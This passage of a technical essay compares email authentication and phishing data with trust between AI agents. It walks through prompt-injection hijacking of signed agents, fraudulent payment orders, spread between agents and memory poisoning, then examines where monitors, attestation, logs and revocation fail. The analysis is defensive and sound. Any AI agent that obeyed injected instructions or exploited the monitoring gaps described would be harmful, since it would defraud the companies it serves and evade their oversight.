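
So a receiver that refused all mail without a DMARC pass would have stopped about 90% of this phishing, along with 70% of the clean mail. Not passing was also weak evidence of phishing. Clean mail outnumbered phishing by about 9,000 to one that month, and by about 7,200 to one among messages that did not pass DMARC. Among messages that passed, the ratio was about 26,000 to one.

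Luo and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell phishing from clean mail using 12 features. The authentication results were the least important, and the most important were how many phishing emails an internet address had sent and what share of its mail was phishing. The ranking probably understates the importance of authentication somewhat, because this measure tends to favor features with many possible values over those with only two. But the pass rates in the table also suggest that authentication does little to separate phishing from clean mail.

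The study predates Gmail's 2022 and 2024 rules. Its detectors checked only for phishing that contained links, and it counted any phishing they missed as clean.

Newer figures are much higher, and they come from Darktrace, which sells email security. Of the 17.8 million phishing emails Darktrace detected between December 2023 and July 2024, 62% passed DMARC checks, according to BetaNews' *62 percent of phishing emails pass DMARC checks*. Darktrace (2026) counts 32 million phishing emails for 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify* reports that 70% of them passed.

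The figures 10.4%, 62% and 70% do not establish a trend, because the samples differ. Suppose attackers send 1,000 phishing emails, of which 400 pass DMARC. A mail provider's filter removes 480 of the 600 that fail and 80 of the 400 that pass. A security product placed after the filter would receive 440 emails, of which 320, or 73%, pass. If the same product were placed before the filter, the pass rate would be 40%, even though the attackers sent the same emails.

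The reported pass rate also depends on how the vendor detects phishing. If its software treats a DMARC failure as a warning sign, it will catch more of the failing messages and report a lower rate. It also matters whether the vendor counts emails or campaigns, since one large campaign from an authenticated domain can include more emails than thousands of small ones combined.

Filters can't explain the whole difference, though. Three quarters of the organizations in Luo and colleagues' data had an extra filter in front of their mail, and the pass rate was still only 10.4%. The spread of DMARC probably accounts for much of the rest. In early 2020, most mail of any kind didn't pass. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* reports that 89% of the messages scanned that quarter by the internet company Cloudflare's email security passed. Attackers who set up their domains as other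 senders do will also pass.

Cloudflare's own figures vary with the sample. DMARCPulse cites a Cloudflare report in which nearly 46% of 450 million emails failed DMARC, and argues that many of the failures were legitimate messages. In the second quarter of 2026, Cloudflare rated 14.7% of messages as malicious, while 12.7% failed DMARC or came from domains without a policy. If both percentages refer to the same messages, some of the malicious mail must have passed DMARC, which supports Darktrace's general point but doesn't settle the percentage.

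Most of the methods in the first table work without DMARC malfunctioning, although BetaNews writes that phishing emails "bypassed" it. The 70% figure is the share of phishing emails that pass DMARC. Phishing makes up a far smaller share of all the mail that passes.

Authentication failures have probably replaced passes as the stronger evidence of whether a message is phishing. In Luo and colleagues' data, a pass cut the odds of phishing by about two thirds, while a failure multiplied them by only 1.3. If 70% of phishing and 89% of clean mail pass today, a pass cuts the odds by about a fifth, and a failure multiplies them by 2.7. These newer figures are rough because they combine samples from two vendors. But the direction of the change makes sense, because passing does little to set a sender apart once nearly all honest senders authenticate their mail.

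### What a domain's record is worth

Authentication made it practical to judge a domain by its past mail. When anyone could write bank.example in the "From" line, complaints about forged mail would have counted against the bank. Now an email provider can attribute most complaints about a domain to mail that its owner authorized.

Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that Gmail users report as spam below 0.1%, and never to let it reach 0.3%. For a company that sends 5,000 messages a day, 0.3% is 15 complaints. At a higher rate, more of the company's mail will miss the inbox, though Google doesn't automatically block it. The company also can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

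This threat works on a bank or a shop, which can't easily change its domain name, but a spammer can abandon his. If a domain costs $10 a year, he can buy 200 of them for $2,000. He could then try to send 2,500 messages a day from each, or half a million in total, without any one domain counting as a bulk sender. *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026), from the industry group APWG, lists the domain sellers that business-email scammers use most, with NameSilo and NameCheap at the top.

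Providers respond by trusting new domains less. Google advises senders to increase their volume gradually and gives new bulk domains less time to comply with its rules. Much of the spammer's mail may therefore go to the spam folder, but so may mail from an honest company with a new domain.

New domains may be a smaller part of the problem than this suggests. Digital IT News' *Darktrace Annual Threat Report 2026 Released* repeats Darktrace's claim that new domains weaken defenses based on reputation, and reports that over 1.6 million phishing emails came from them in 2025, 5% of Darktrace's total. Even if all of these emails passed DMARC, they would be only about 7% of the phishing that passed. The rest must have come from older domains, hijacked accounts and abused services, although Darktrace may not count a domain as new if the attacker bought it months earlier and waited.

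Hijacked accounts and abused services are harder for a reputation system to handle because the attacker sends from an account or service that already has a good record. Luo and colleagues found that three networks belonging to Amazon and Microsoft sent 31% of all the phishing in their data, mostly from servers that customers can rent. The same networks sent 60% of the clean mail, so no receiver could block them without losing that mail too. One address at Amazon that had sent 1,500 to 2,000 clean emails also sent 115 phishing emails over about a week. The phishing emails appeared to come from one person's corporate account, which an attacker had probably taken over.

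Attackers can also finish sending before they build up a bad record. One Russian hosting company's network sent 1,673 phishing emails in January 2021, and its busiest addresses sent all of theirs within 30 minutes. Of 132 networks that sent a high proportion of phishing in at least one month, only nine did so in all three months.

Reputation still helped when Luo and colleagues recalculated it every day. Barracuda ran their detector for four and a half months, and it found 3–5% more phishing than the company's existing tools. Barracuda's staff checked a sample by hand and found no false alarms.

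### Signed caller ID

Telephone companies have tried the same defense against robocalls. Under STIR/SHAKEN, which US regulators required large carriers to adopt by mid-2021, the carrier where a call begins signs the caller's number. It should give a call its highest rating only if it knows the customer and has confirmed that the customer may use that number, so a scammer who fakes a bank's number shouldn't get this rating.

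A robocaller who rents a thousand numbers has the right to use them, so his calls can get the highest rating. He is in the same position as the spammer with his own domains. Investigators can use the signature to identify which carrier let the call in, provided the signature stays with the call. Older telephone equipment can't carry it, much as a mailing list breaks a DKIM signature.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

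Authenticated phishing persists because new identities are cheap and attackers can hijack senders that already have a good reputation. Agents have both problems, and AgentDID estimates that a new identity costs less than a dollar. In other respects, email is a misleading comparison for agents.

Some of the differences favor agents. A mail provider has to accept messages from strangers, but agent B can refuse everyone except agent A and a few others whose keys its harness has stored. The attacker's own domain, the look-alike domain and the misleading display name then all fail, because the software compares keys, not names. Replay also fails if the signature covers the recipient and a one-use number. Of the six methods, only the hijacked sender and the service that signs other people's text remain.

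A new system can also refuse unsigned messages from the first day. A company that sets up ten agents can have all ten sign every message from the start, whereas mail providers in 2020 could not refuse unauthenticated messages without losing most of their customers' mail. But an agent that answers questions from the public is closer to a mail provider, because it has to read messages from unknown senders, and all six methods work on it.

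The most important difference from email is that an attacker can take control of an agent just by getting it to read something, as Lupinacci and colleagues did to 15 of 18 models with planted documents. Delivering a phisher's message doesn't give him control of the mail server, and to hijack an email account he usually has to trick a person into giving up a password. With agents, a message that passes the signature check may itself hijack the receiver.

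This changes how fast a compromise can spread. Suppose each hijacked agent writes to 20 others, and one in ten of them obeys. Each then hijacks two more, so an attack that starts with one agent adds 1,024 in the tenth round alone, all of which sign their messages correctly. Nobody has measured these rates in real use, and the spread would slow as fewer new agents remained. Hijacked email accounts can spread phishing to their contacts in a similar way, but each step waits until somebody opens the message and types in a password.

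Email's defenses also rely on that delay. A provider can learn from the first people who report a message and move the remaining copies to spam before others open them. Gmail updates its complaint rates once a day. Agent B might read a fraudulent order and pay it within seconds, and it doesn't normally report spam. Unless its operator has someone check the order first, the first complaint may come from the company's accountant at the end of the month.

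## What can be added when a verified sender may be compromised

The company that runs agent A can't guarantee that A will never be hijacked, but it can protect A's key, check A's software, monitor what A does and cut A off when something looks wrong. Agent B can also ask for a second opinion before it pays. Each measure works against only some kinds of compromise.

### Keeping the signing key away from the model

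If agent A's private key is in a file that A can open, hidden text in an email may get A to send the key to an attacker. The attacker can then sign orders in A's name from their own computer, even after the company has shut A down.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of protocols for trust between agents in which a separate piece of software, the "kernel", holds the key. The agent can ask the kernel for a signature but never sees the key. The kernel can store the key in a file that only one user account can read, in the operating system's password store, or in a hardware enclave, which is a protected area of the processor. Zou and colleagues recommend the file only for development and testing. It would be a poor choice for an agent like Ash, which had unrestricted access to the command line, because such an agent could read the file if it ran under the same user account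 as the kernel.

An attacker who hijacks A under this design can't steal the key, but while he controls A, he can make it request signatures. The kernel receives a request to sign "pay invoice 4418, €9,800", which looks like any other order.

InterSAGE rests on three assumptions:

- The registry that certifies agents is honest and accurate, and nobody has stolen its root key.
- The kernel enforces the limits on delegated authority and signs nothing without authorization. An attacker may control the rest of the agent, including what the model reads and which tools it calls, but can't extract the key or take over the kernel.
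- The signature scheme and the hash function are secure.

The second assumption leaves open what to do about a hijacked A, which is still authorized to order payments. Zou and colleagues put an injected agent's misuse of its authorized powers outside the protocol's scope and call it a failure of the model. They also write that they "prove" the protocol's security properties, but they list formal verification, performance tests and trial attacks among their future work, so InterSAGE is best read as an untested design.

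A separate kernel gives more protection if the operator sets rules about what it may sign. A's kernel could refuse to sign any payment to an account that isn't in the company's supplier records. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest similar precautions for their credential wallet, such as limiting the number of requests and asking the user to approve each use. The wallet would also send its signed statement straight to the service and tell the agent only whether the service accepted it. Every refusal should read the same, because a hijacked agent could otherwise work out the rules from the replies to repeated requests. The kernel would still sign a fraudulent order that satisfies all the rules.

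### What a hardware enclave measures

Attestation gives B evidence about the software that A runs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual method, which for agent A would work like this:

1. A's machine loads A's program into an enclave, which even the operating system and the cloud provider's administrators can't read or modify.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the exact program image it has loaded. This hash is called the measurement.
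3. B's harness sends a random number. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, the number and the public key that A is using for the connection.
4. B's harness checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's manufacturer and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

B now has good evidence that the expected program is running in a genuine enclave and holds the key at the other end of the connection. This would expose an intruder who had replaced A's program, and the enclave would keep a dishonest cloud administrator from reading A's key out of memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of such hardware for agents, names the malicious infrastructure operator as the main adversary the hardware is designed to defeat.

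Suppose B checks A at 9:00, and at 9:05 A reads a supplier's email containing an attacker's hidden instructions. The email enters A's memory as data, like any other email, and doesn't alter the program or the model's weights. If B repeats the check at 9:10, it gets the same measurement, although A is now following the attacker's instructions. A's program still passes emails to the model and carries out the tool calls the model requests, as its developer wrote it to do.

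Forough and colleagues report a real attack of this type, the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Their survey lists the "semantic honesty of an authenticated peer" among what enclaves do not guarantee. Attestation also does not reveal whether someone tampered with the model before the hardware measured it. A model with poisoned weights passes the check as long as B expects the hash of those weights.

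B also has to know what code the expected hash represents. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that a measurement identifies trustworthy code only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild the same image from it. Many companies won't publish their agents' code. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an alternative in which a language model inside an enclave reads the secret code, looks for weaknesses and backdoors, and issues a score tied to the code's hash. B could then rely on the score without seeing the code. But a developer could hide instructions to the auditing model in the code's comments, and the score wouldn't account for any emails A has read since the audit.

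### Hashing the prompt, the memory and the conversation

The program's hash does not cover injected text, so an operator could hash more of what the model reads. How much this helps depends on what the operator includes.

A hash of the system prompt stays the same, because the supplier's email leaves A's standing instructions alone.

A hostile entry in an agent's memory can go unnoticed in the same way. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) defines an agent's identity as the hash of a fixed list of fields and stores its memory separately. The paper proves that the agent can condense its records of past events into general knowledge any number of times without changing the hash. This keeps an agent recognizable as it learns, but it also means that Ash could have saved the link to its "constitution" without changing its identity. If the hash covered the memory too,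 it would change after nearly every conversation, and B couldn't tell a hostile change from an ordinary one.

Xu and colleagues designed their comparison of conversation hashes to catch lost context. It does little against injection because B has no copy of the supplier's email. If A leaves the email out of its hash, the two hashes match and B detects nothing. If A includes it, the hashes differ whenever A reads anything B hasn't seen.

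*A2AS* (2025) attaches to each prompt a hash of its content, origin and other request details, so that software can reject altered prompts. An email that was already hostile when it arrived still passes this check, because its hash is computed from the hostile text.

Lin and colleagues require proof that an agent ran its registered program, but that proof is still valid when the program ran on hostile input. Their design also checks the operator's biometrics so that only the owner can activate the agent. That check should have stopped the fake Chris, but it doesn't catch hidden text in a document, because the text doesn't come from the person operating the agent.

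Hashing everything is more useful for investigations. A's harness could put a hash of all the text A had read into each order it signs. B would learn nothing from the hash at the time, but if the order turned out to be fraudulent, an investigator could ask A's operator for the full text and compare it with the hash, which would reveal any edits.

### Checking what the agent does

AEGIS, the system presented in *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), monitors an agent's actions instead of its code. It is designed for scientific computing clusters, where agents belonging to many users share machines and files. Each agent has a profile listing the files it may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and the amount of data it may send. A program in the operating system records what the agent does and every second sends a signed summary to a central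 verifier, which compares the summary with the profile. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to shared files, suspends it, or shuts it down and revokes its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks on agents with valid credentials. In the first three, the hostile instructions came from a shared data file, a temporary folder that other users could write to, and a compromised tool. In the fourth, one hijacked agent left sensitive data in a shared location, and another agent picked it up and sent it out.

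AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after about half a second. That delay was mostly due to the test's design, because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting period. With reports every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. Between 50 and 519 bytes left the machine before detection. That is very little scientific data, but it is enough to hold an Ed25519 private key, which is 32 bytes long.

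In a separate simulation, three simpler defenses each caught two of the four attacks, and another that analyzed each agent's behavior individually caught none. To catch the pair of cooperating agents, AEGIS had to detect that one had read what the other had written.

AEGIS's perfect score depends on having anticipated the attacks. When Li and colleagues switched off any one of four specialized checks in the simulation, exactly one attack got through. A profile that only restricted file locations caught none. One of the four checks, which searches for known injection phrases, is off by default. AEGIS raised no alarms over 42 legitimate actions, but that is a small sample. If the true false alarm rate were 7% per action, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no alarms in 42 actions.

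AEGIS would probably miss the fraudulent invoice, because A sends it using its normal tools and to agent B, which it contacts every day. Li and colleagues write that hijacked agents "inevitably produce" violations, but this is true only if the attacker wants something that the profile forbids. They acknowledge that actions the profile fails to cover don't count as violations. For a payment agent, the profile would have to cover accounts and amounts, and would then largely duplicate the kernel's signing rules.

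### Signed logs

After someone notices a hostile order, the company needs to know where it came from and who else received a similar one. In InterSAGE, the kernel signs a record of every tool call, message, delegation and payment. Each record includes the time, the result and a hash of the previous record. Changing an old record breaks the hash chain from that point on, and a hijacked agent can't forge a replacement because it doesn't have the signing key.

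Suppose B's accountant finds the payment to the wrong account. The signature traces the order to A, and A's log shows that A opened a supplier's email two minutes before sending the order. The log also lists the 14 other agents that A wrote to afterwards, and their logs show what they did next. If A's log has no record of the order, somebody else probably used A's key.

The harness should write these records from the tool calls it carries out, because if the model described its own actions, a hijacked A could have the kernel sign a false account. Whoever controls the kernel can rebuild and re-sign the whole chain, so a log alone is weak evidence when the operator is hostile. Zou and colleagues suggest regularly sending the latest hash to a public timestamping service, which would expose any later rewriting.

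An investigator may have to look far back. Chu describes attacks in which a document corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated task weeks later, with nothing unusual visible at either point. The email that A read two minutes before the order might then be harmless.

*Airlock* (2026) uses this kind of information while the agents are still running. It keeps a graph of which agents have influenced which others. To contain a compromise, it makes a minimum cut, which removes the smallest set of links needed to separate one part of the graph from another. If ten suspect agents can reach the rest of the company only through two links, cutting those two links isolates the suspect agents, and the other agents can keep working.

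### Cutting off a hijacked agent

The company can stop B and other receivers from accepting A's messages by letting A's credentials expire or by revoking them. If a compromised agent keeps its access until its credential expires, *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) measures the damage as the number of operations per hour times the credential's lifetime in hours. An agent that makes 10 unauthorized calls a minute can make 600 with a one-hour credential and 50 with a five-minute one.

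Subramanian and Sengupta suggest five-minute tokens as one option, though these need frequent renewal. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) also recommends short-lived keys because they limit the worst-case loss even if revocation comes late. But a short lifetime helps automatically only against a thief who can't renew the stolen credential. A hijacked agent can request a new token every fiveminutes, as an honest agent would, and will receive one until somebody tells the issuer to refuse.

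With longer-lived credentials, the issuer has to tell receivers when it revokes one. Receivers can check with the issuer before accepting each message, which adds delay, or the issuer can send them a notice. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines a standard format for such notices, such as one reporting that a session is no longer valid. A notice can arrive within seconds, but the issuer can't send it until somebody has detected the hijacking.

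*Optional Traps* (2026) tested a way to combine detection and revocation. The defenders planted fake credentials that no honest agent should need, and the server revoked the access of any agent that used one. In one test, the server revoked three attacking agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after sending them the fake credentials. It refused their 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access. Revocation was immediate after use, so these times mainly measure how long the attackers took to try the credentials.

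The trap also caught an honest agent, which had the correct key in its prompt but used the "leaked" credential it found instead and lost its access. And a trap only works on an attacker who looks for credentials. The person behind the false invoice doesn't need any more, because A can already order payments.

### Deciding which agents to cut off

When InterSAGE revokes A, it also revokes every agent that got its authority from A, directly or through other agents. *VERA* (2026) instead withdraws a single grant of authority, so an agent with another valid grant can continue. If agent C works for both A and agent D, VERA can end C's work for A without affecting its work for D.

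Both systems trace grants of authority, but a hijacking spreads through messages. If A hijacked C by sending it hostile text, C remains dangerous when it works for D. A may also have hijacked agent E, which neither system would act against because A never gave it any authority. InterSAGE may also shut down a dozen agents that A authorized last month and hasn't written to since. To find the agents at risk, the company needs the message logs as well as the record of grants.

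Revocation across companies is even harder. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* quotes the OpenID Foundation as calling it "largely unsolved" for chains of grants that agents narrow offline.

The company also has to clean an agent before giving it new credentials. If the hostile text is in A's memory file, A will read it again after the restart. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore lists rebuilding an agent's stored state and disabling automatic forwarding alongside revocation. It argues that such steps can stop a chain of infections even when nobody fully understands what started it.

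### How quickly revocation has to work

According to the same paper, an attack can spread from agent to agent faster than people can respond by hand. The paper cites AgentWorm, a controlled experiment in which one message started a lasting infection that spread over several hops.

Suppose, for illustration, that each hijacked agent sends 5 hostile messages an hour, each to a different healthy agent, and that 10% of them hijack the recipient. Each hijacked agent then causes 0.5 new hijackings an hour, or 0.5T in total if the company revokes it T hours after it was hijacked. The outbreak reliably shrinks only if 0.5T is below 1, so the company has to revoke every hijacked agent in less than 2 hours.

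| Time until revocation | New cases per hijacked agent | Average total, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 hours | 0.75 | 4 |
| 2 hours | 1 | No limit |
| 4 hours | 2 | No limit |

For any T below 2 hours, the total is 1/(1 − 0.5T), which rises steeply as T approaches 2 hours and reaches 20 at 1 hour and 54 minutes. In a real company, the spread would slow as fewer healthy agents remained.

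An outbreak can grow even when the company catches most hijacked agents well inside the limit, if a few go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose the company catches nine out of ten within an hour but takes 24 hours to catch the tenth. The nine cause 0.5 new cases each and the tenth causes 12, for an average of 1.65. Each hijacked agent then leads to more than one new case on average, so the outbreak grows.

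An attacker can also gain by going slowly. Suppose 10% of messages hijack another agent. If each hijacked agent sends 5 messages an hour and the company catches it after one hour, it hijacks an average of 0.5 others. If it sends only 1 message an hour and this keeps it hidden for 20 hours, it hijacks an average of 2. The attack grows if each agent sends more than ten messages before the company stops it. Making agents harder to hijack raises that limit. If only 5% of messages worked, the limit would be 20, and the company would have 4 hours instead of 2 to catch an agent sending 5 messages an hour.

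The experiments with AEGIS and the planted credentials suggest that software can react in under a minute to behavior it has rules for. People can take much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The incident illustrates how long it can take to trace an attack to its source, although it was not an outbreak of hijacked agents. In the example, an agent that went unnoticed for a week would cause 84 new cases.

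Tracing can make up for fairly slow detection. Suppose T is 3 hours, so that each hijacked agent causes 1.5 new cases and the outbreak would grow without tracing. When the company discovers the first hijacked agent, it follows the logs and immediately pauses every agent that received a message from it, every agent those agents wrote to, and so on. The outbreak then ends 3 hours after it began, having grown to e^(0.5 × 3), or about 4.5 agents on average. If discovery took 24 hours, the same formula would give over 160,000.

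The 3.5 new hijackings took about 35 messages, so pausing everyone would also stop about 31 healthy agents. The company could reduce the disruption by first blocking only the agents' payments and outgoing messages, then letting each agent resume after a check.

### Why a good record can mislead

B could also judge A by its past orders. A reputation score helps against an agent that has cheated before or has no record, but it does little against one that became hostile only recently.

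Zou and colleagues make a similar objection to a design by Huang and colleagues that scores trust from behavior. An agent that hasn't yet behaved unusually keeps its high score, even if somebody has quietly given it more permissions.

Suppose B pays without further checks if at least 99% of the sender's past orders were honest. A has sent 1,000 orders, all of them honest. An attacker hijacks A and sends orders to pay false invoices of €9,800 each. After ten of them, A's score is 1,000 out of 1,010, which is just above 99%, so B pays the eleventh too. By the time the score falls below the limit, the company has lost €107,800. This assumes that B learns of each fraud before the next order arrives. If the accountant discovers them all at the end of the month, the score doesn't limit the loss.

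The good record also makes A worth hijacking. An attacker will prefer an agent with 1,000 honest orders to a new one that B watches closely, just as phishers like to send from established email accounts.

B could count only the last 20 orders, so that a single known fraud would lower the score to 95% and stop further payments. But one honest mistake would have the same effect, and a patient attacker could restore the score with 20 genuine orders. It seems better for B to use reputation to decide how much attention to give small orders, and to require separate confirmation for large orders and for any payment to a new account, whatever the sender's record.

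### Confirmation by several signers

B could require a second signature, from agent C, on every payment above €5,000. An attacker who has stolen A's key or hijacked A would then also have to steal C's key or hijack C.

How much a second signature reduces the risk depends on whether the two agents fail independently. Suppose a hostile email has a 5% chance of hijacking each agent. If the failures are independent, both agents fail 0.25% of the time. But if C runs the same model as A and reads the same email, text that works on one will probably work on the other. If it does so in four cases out of five, both fail 4% of the time, which is 16 times as often. The second signature then reduces the risk only from 5% to 4%, although B's records show that two agents approved the payment.

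Adding more signers can make matters worse. If any two of three independent agents can approve a payment, an attacker has three pairs to choose from and gets at least two signatures about 0.7% of the time. The company can still pay when one agent is offline, but it has less protection than it would with only two agents who must both sign.

Giving C a different model should help somewhat, though Lupinacci and colleagues' hidden text worked on most of the models they tested. Giving C different information seems more promising. If C gets only the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and compares them with the company's own records, the email cannot reach it. Ordinary software can make that comparison without a language model. If C instead gets A's summary of the email, A can pass on the hostile text.

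Records don't help with a new supplier or a genuine change of bank details. Somebody then has to contact the supplier using contact details that didn't come from the email, such as the phone number in the signed contract. This takes a few minutes, so it is practical for a new account but not for every order.

The table shows how these measures apply to the four kinds of compromise. A fraudulent order that looks like A's ordinary work gets past most of them, and independent confirmation is the most likely to stop it before B pays.

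| Measure | Stolen key | Hijacked agent | Hostile operator | Honest agent that relays hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key held by separate software | Prevents most theft | Stops only requests that break the signing rules | No help | Stops only requests that break the signing rules |
| Attestation | Helps if the key stays in the enclave | No help | Reveals a changed program | No help |
| Hash of the system prompt | No help | No help | Reveals an edited prompt | No help |
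| Monitoring of behavior | No help if the thief signs elsewhere | Catches actions outside the permitted profile | Helps if someone else sets the profile | No help |
| Signed logs | Reveal orders missing from the log | Trace the source and the recipients afterwards | Help if others hold copies of the hashes | Trace the text to its source |
| Short-lived credentials and revocation | Limit the damage | Limit the damage after detection | Help if someone else issues the credentials | Little help |
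| Reputation | Little help at first | Little help at first | Helps against repeat offenders | Helps if it happens often |
| Independent confirmation | Helps if the thief lacks the second key | Helps if the second signer doesn't rely on the same text | Helps if the second signer has another operator | Helps if the second signer checks the claim elsewhere |
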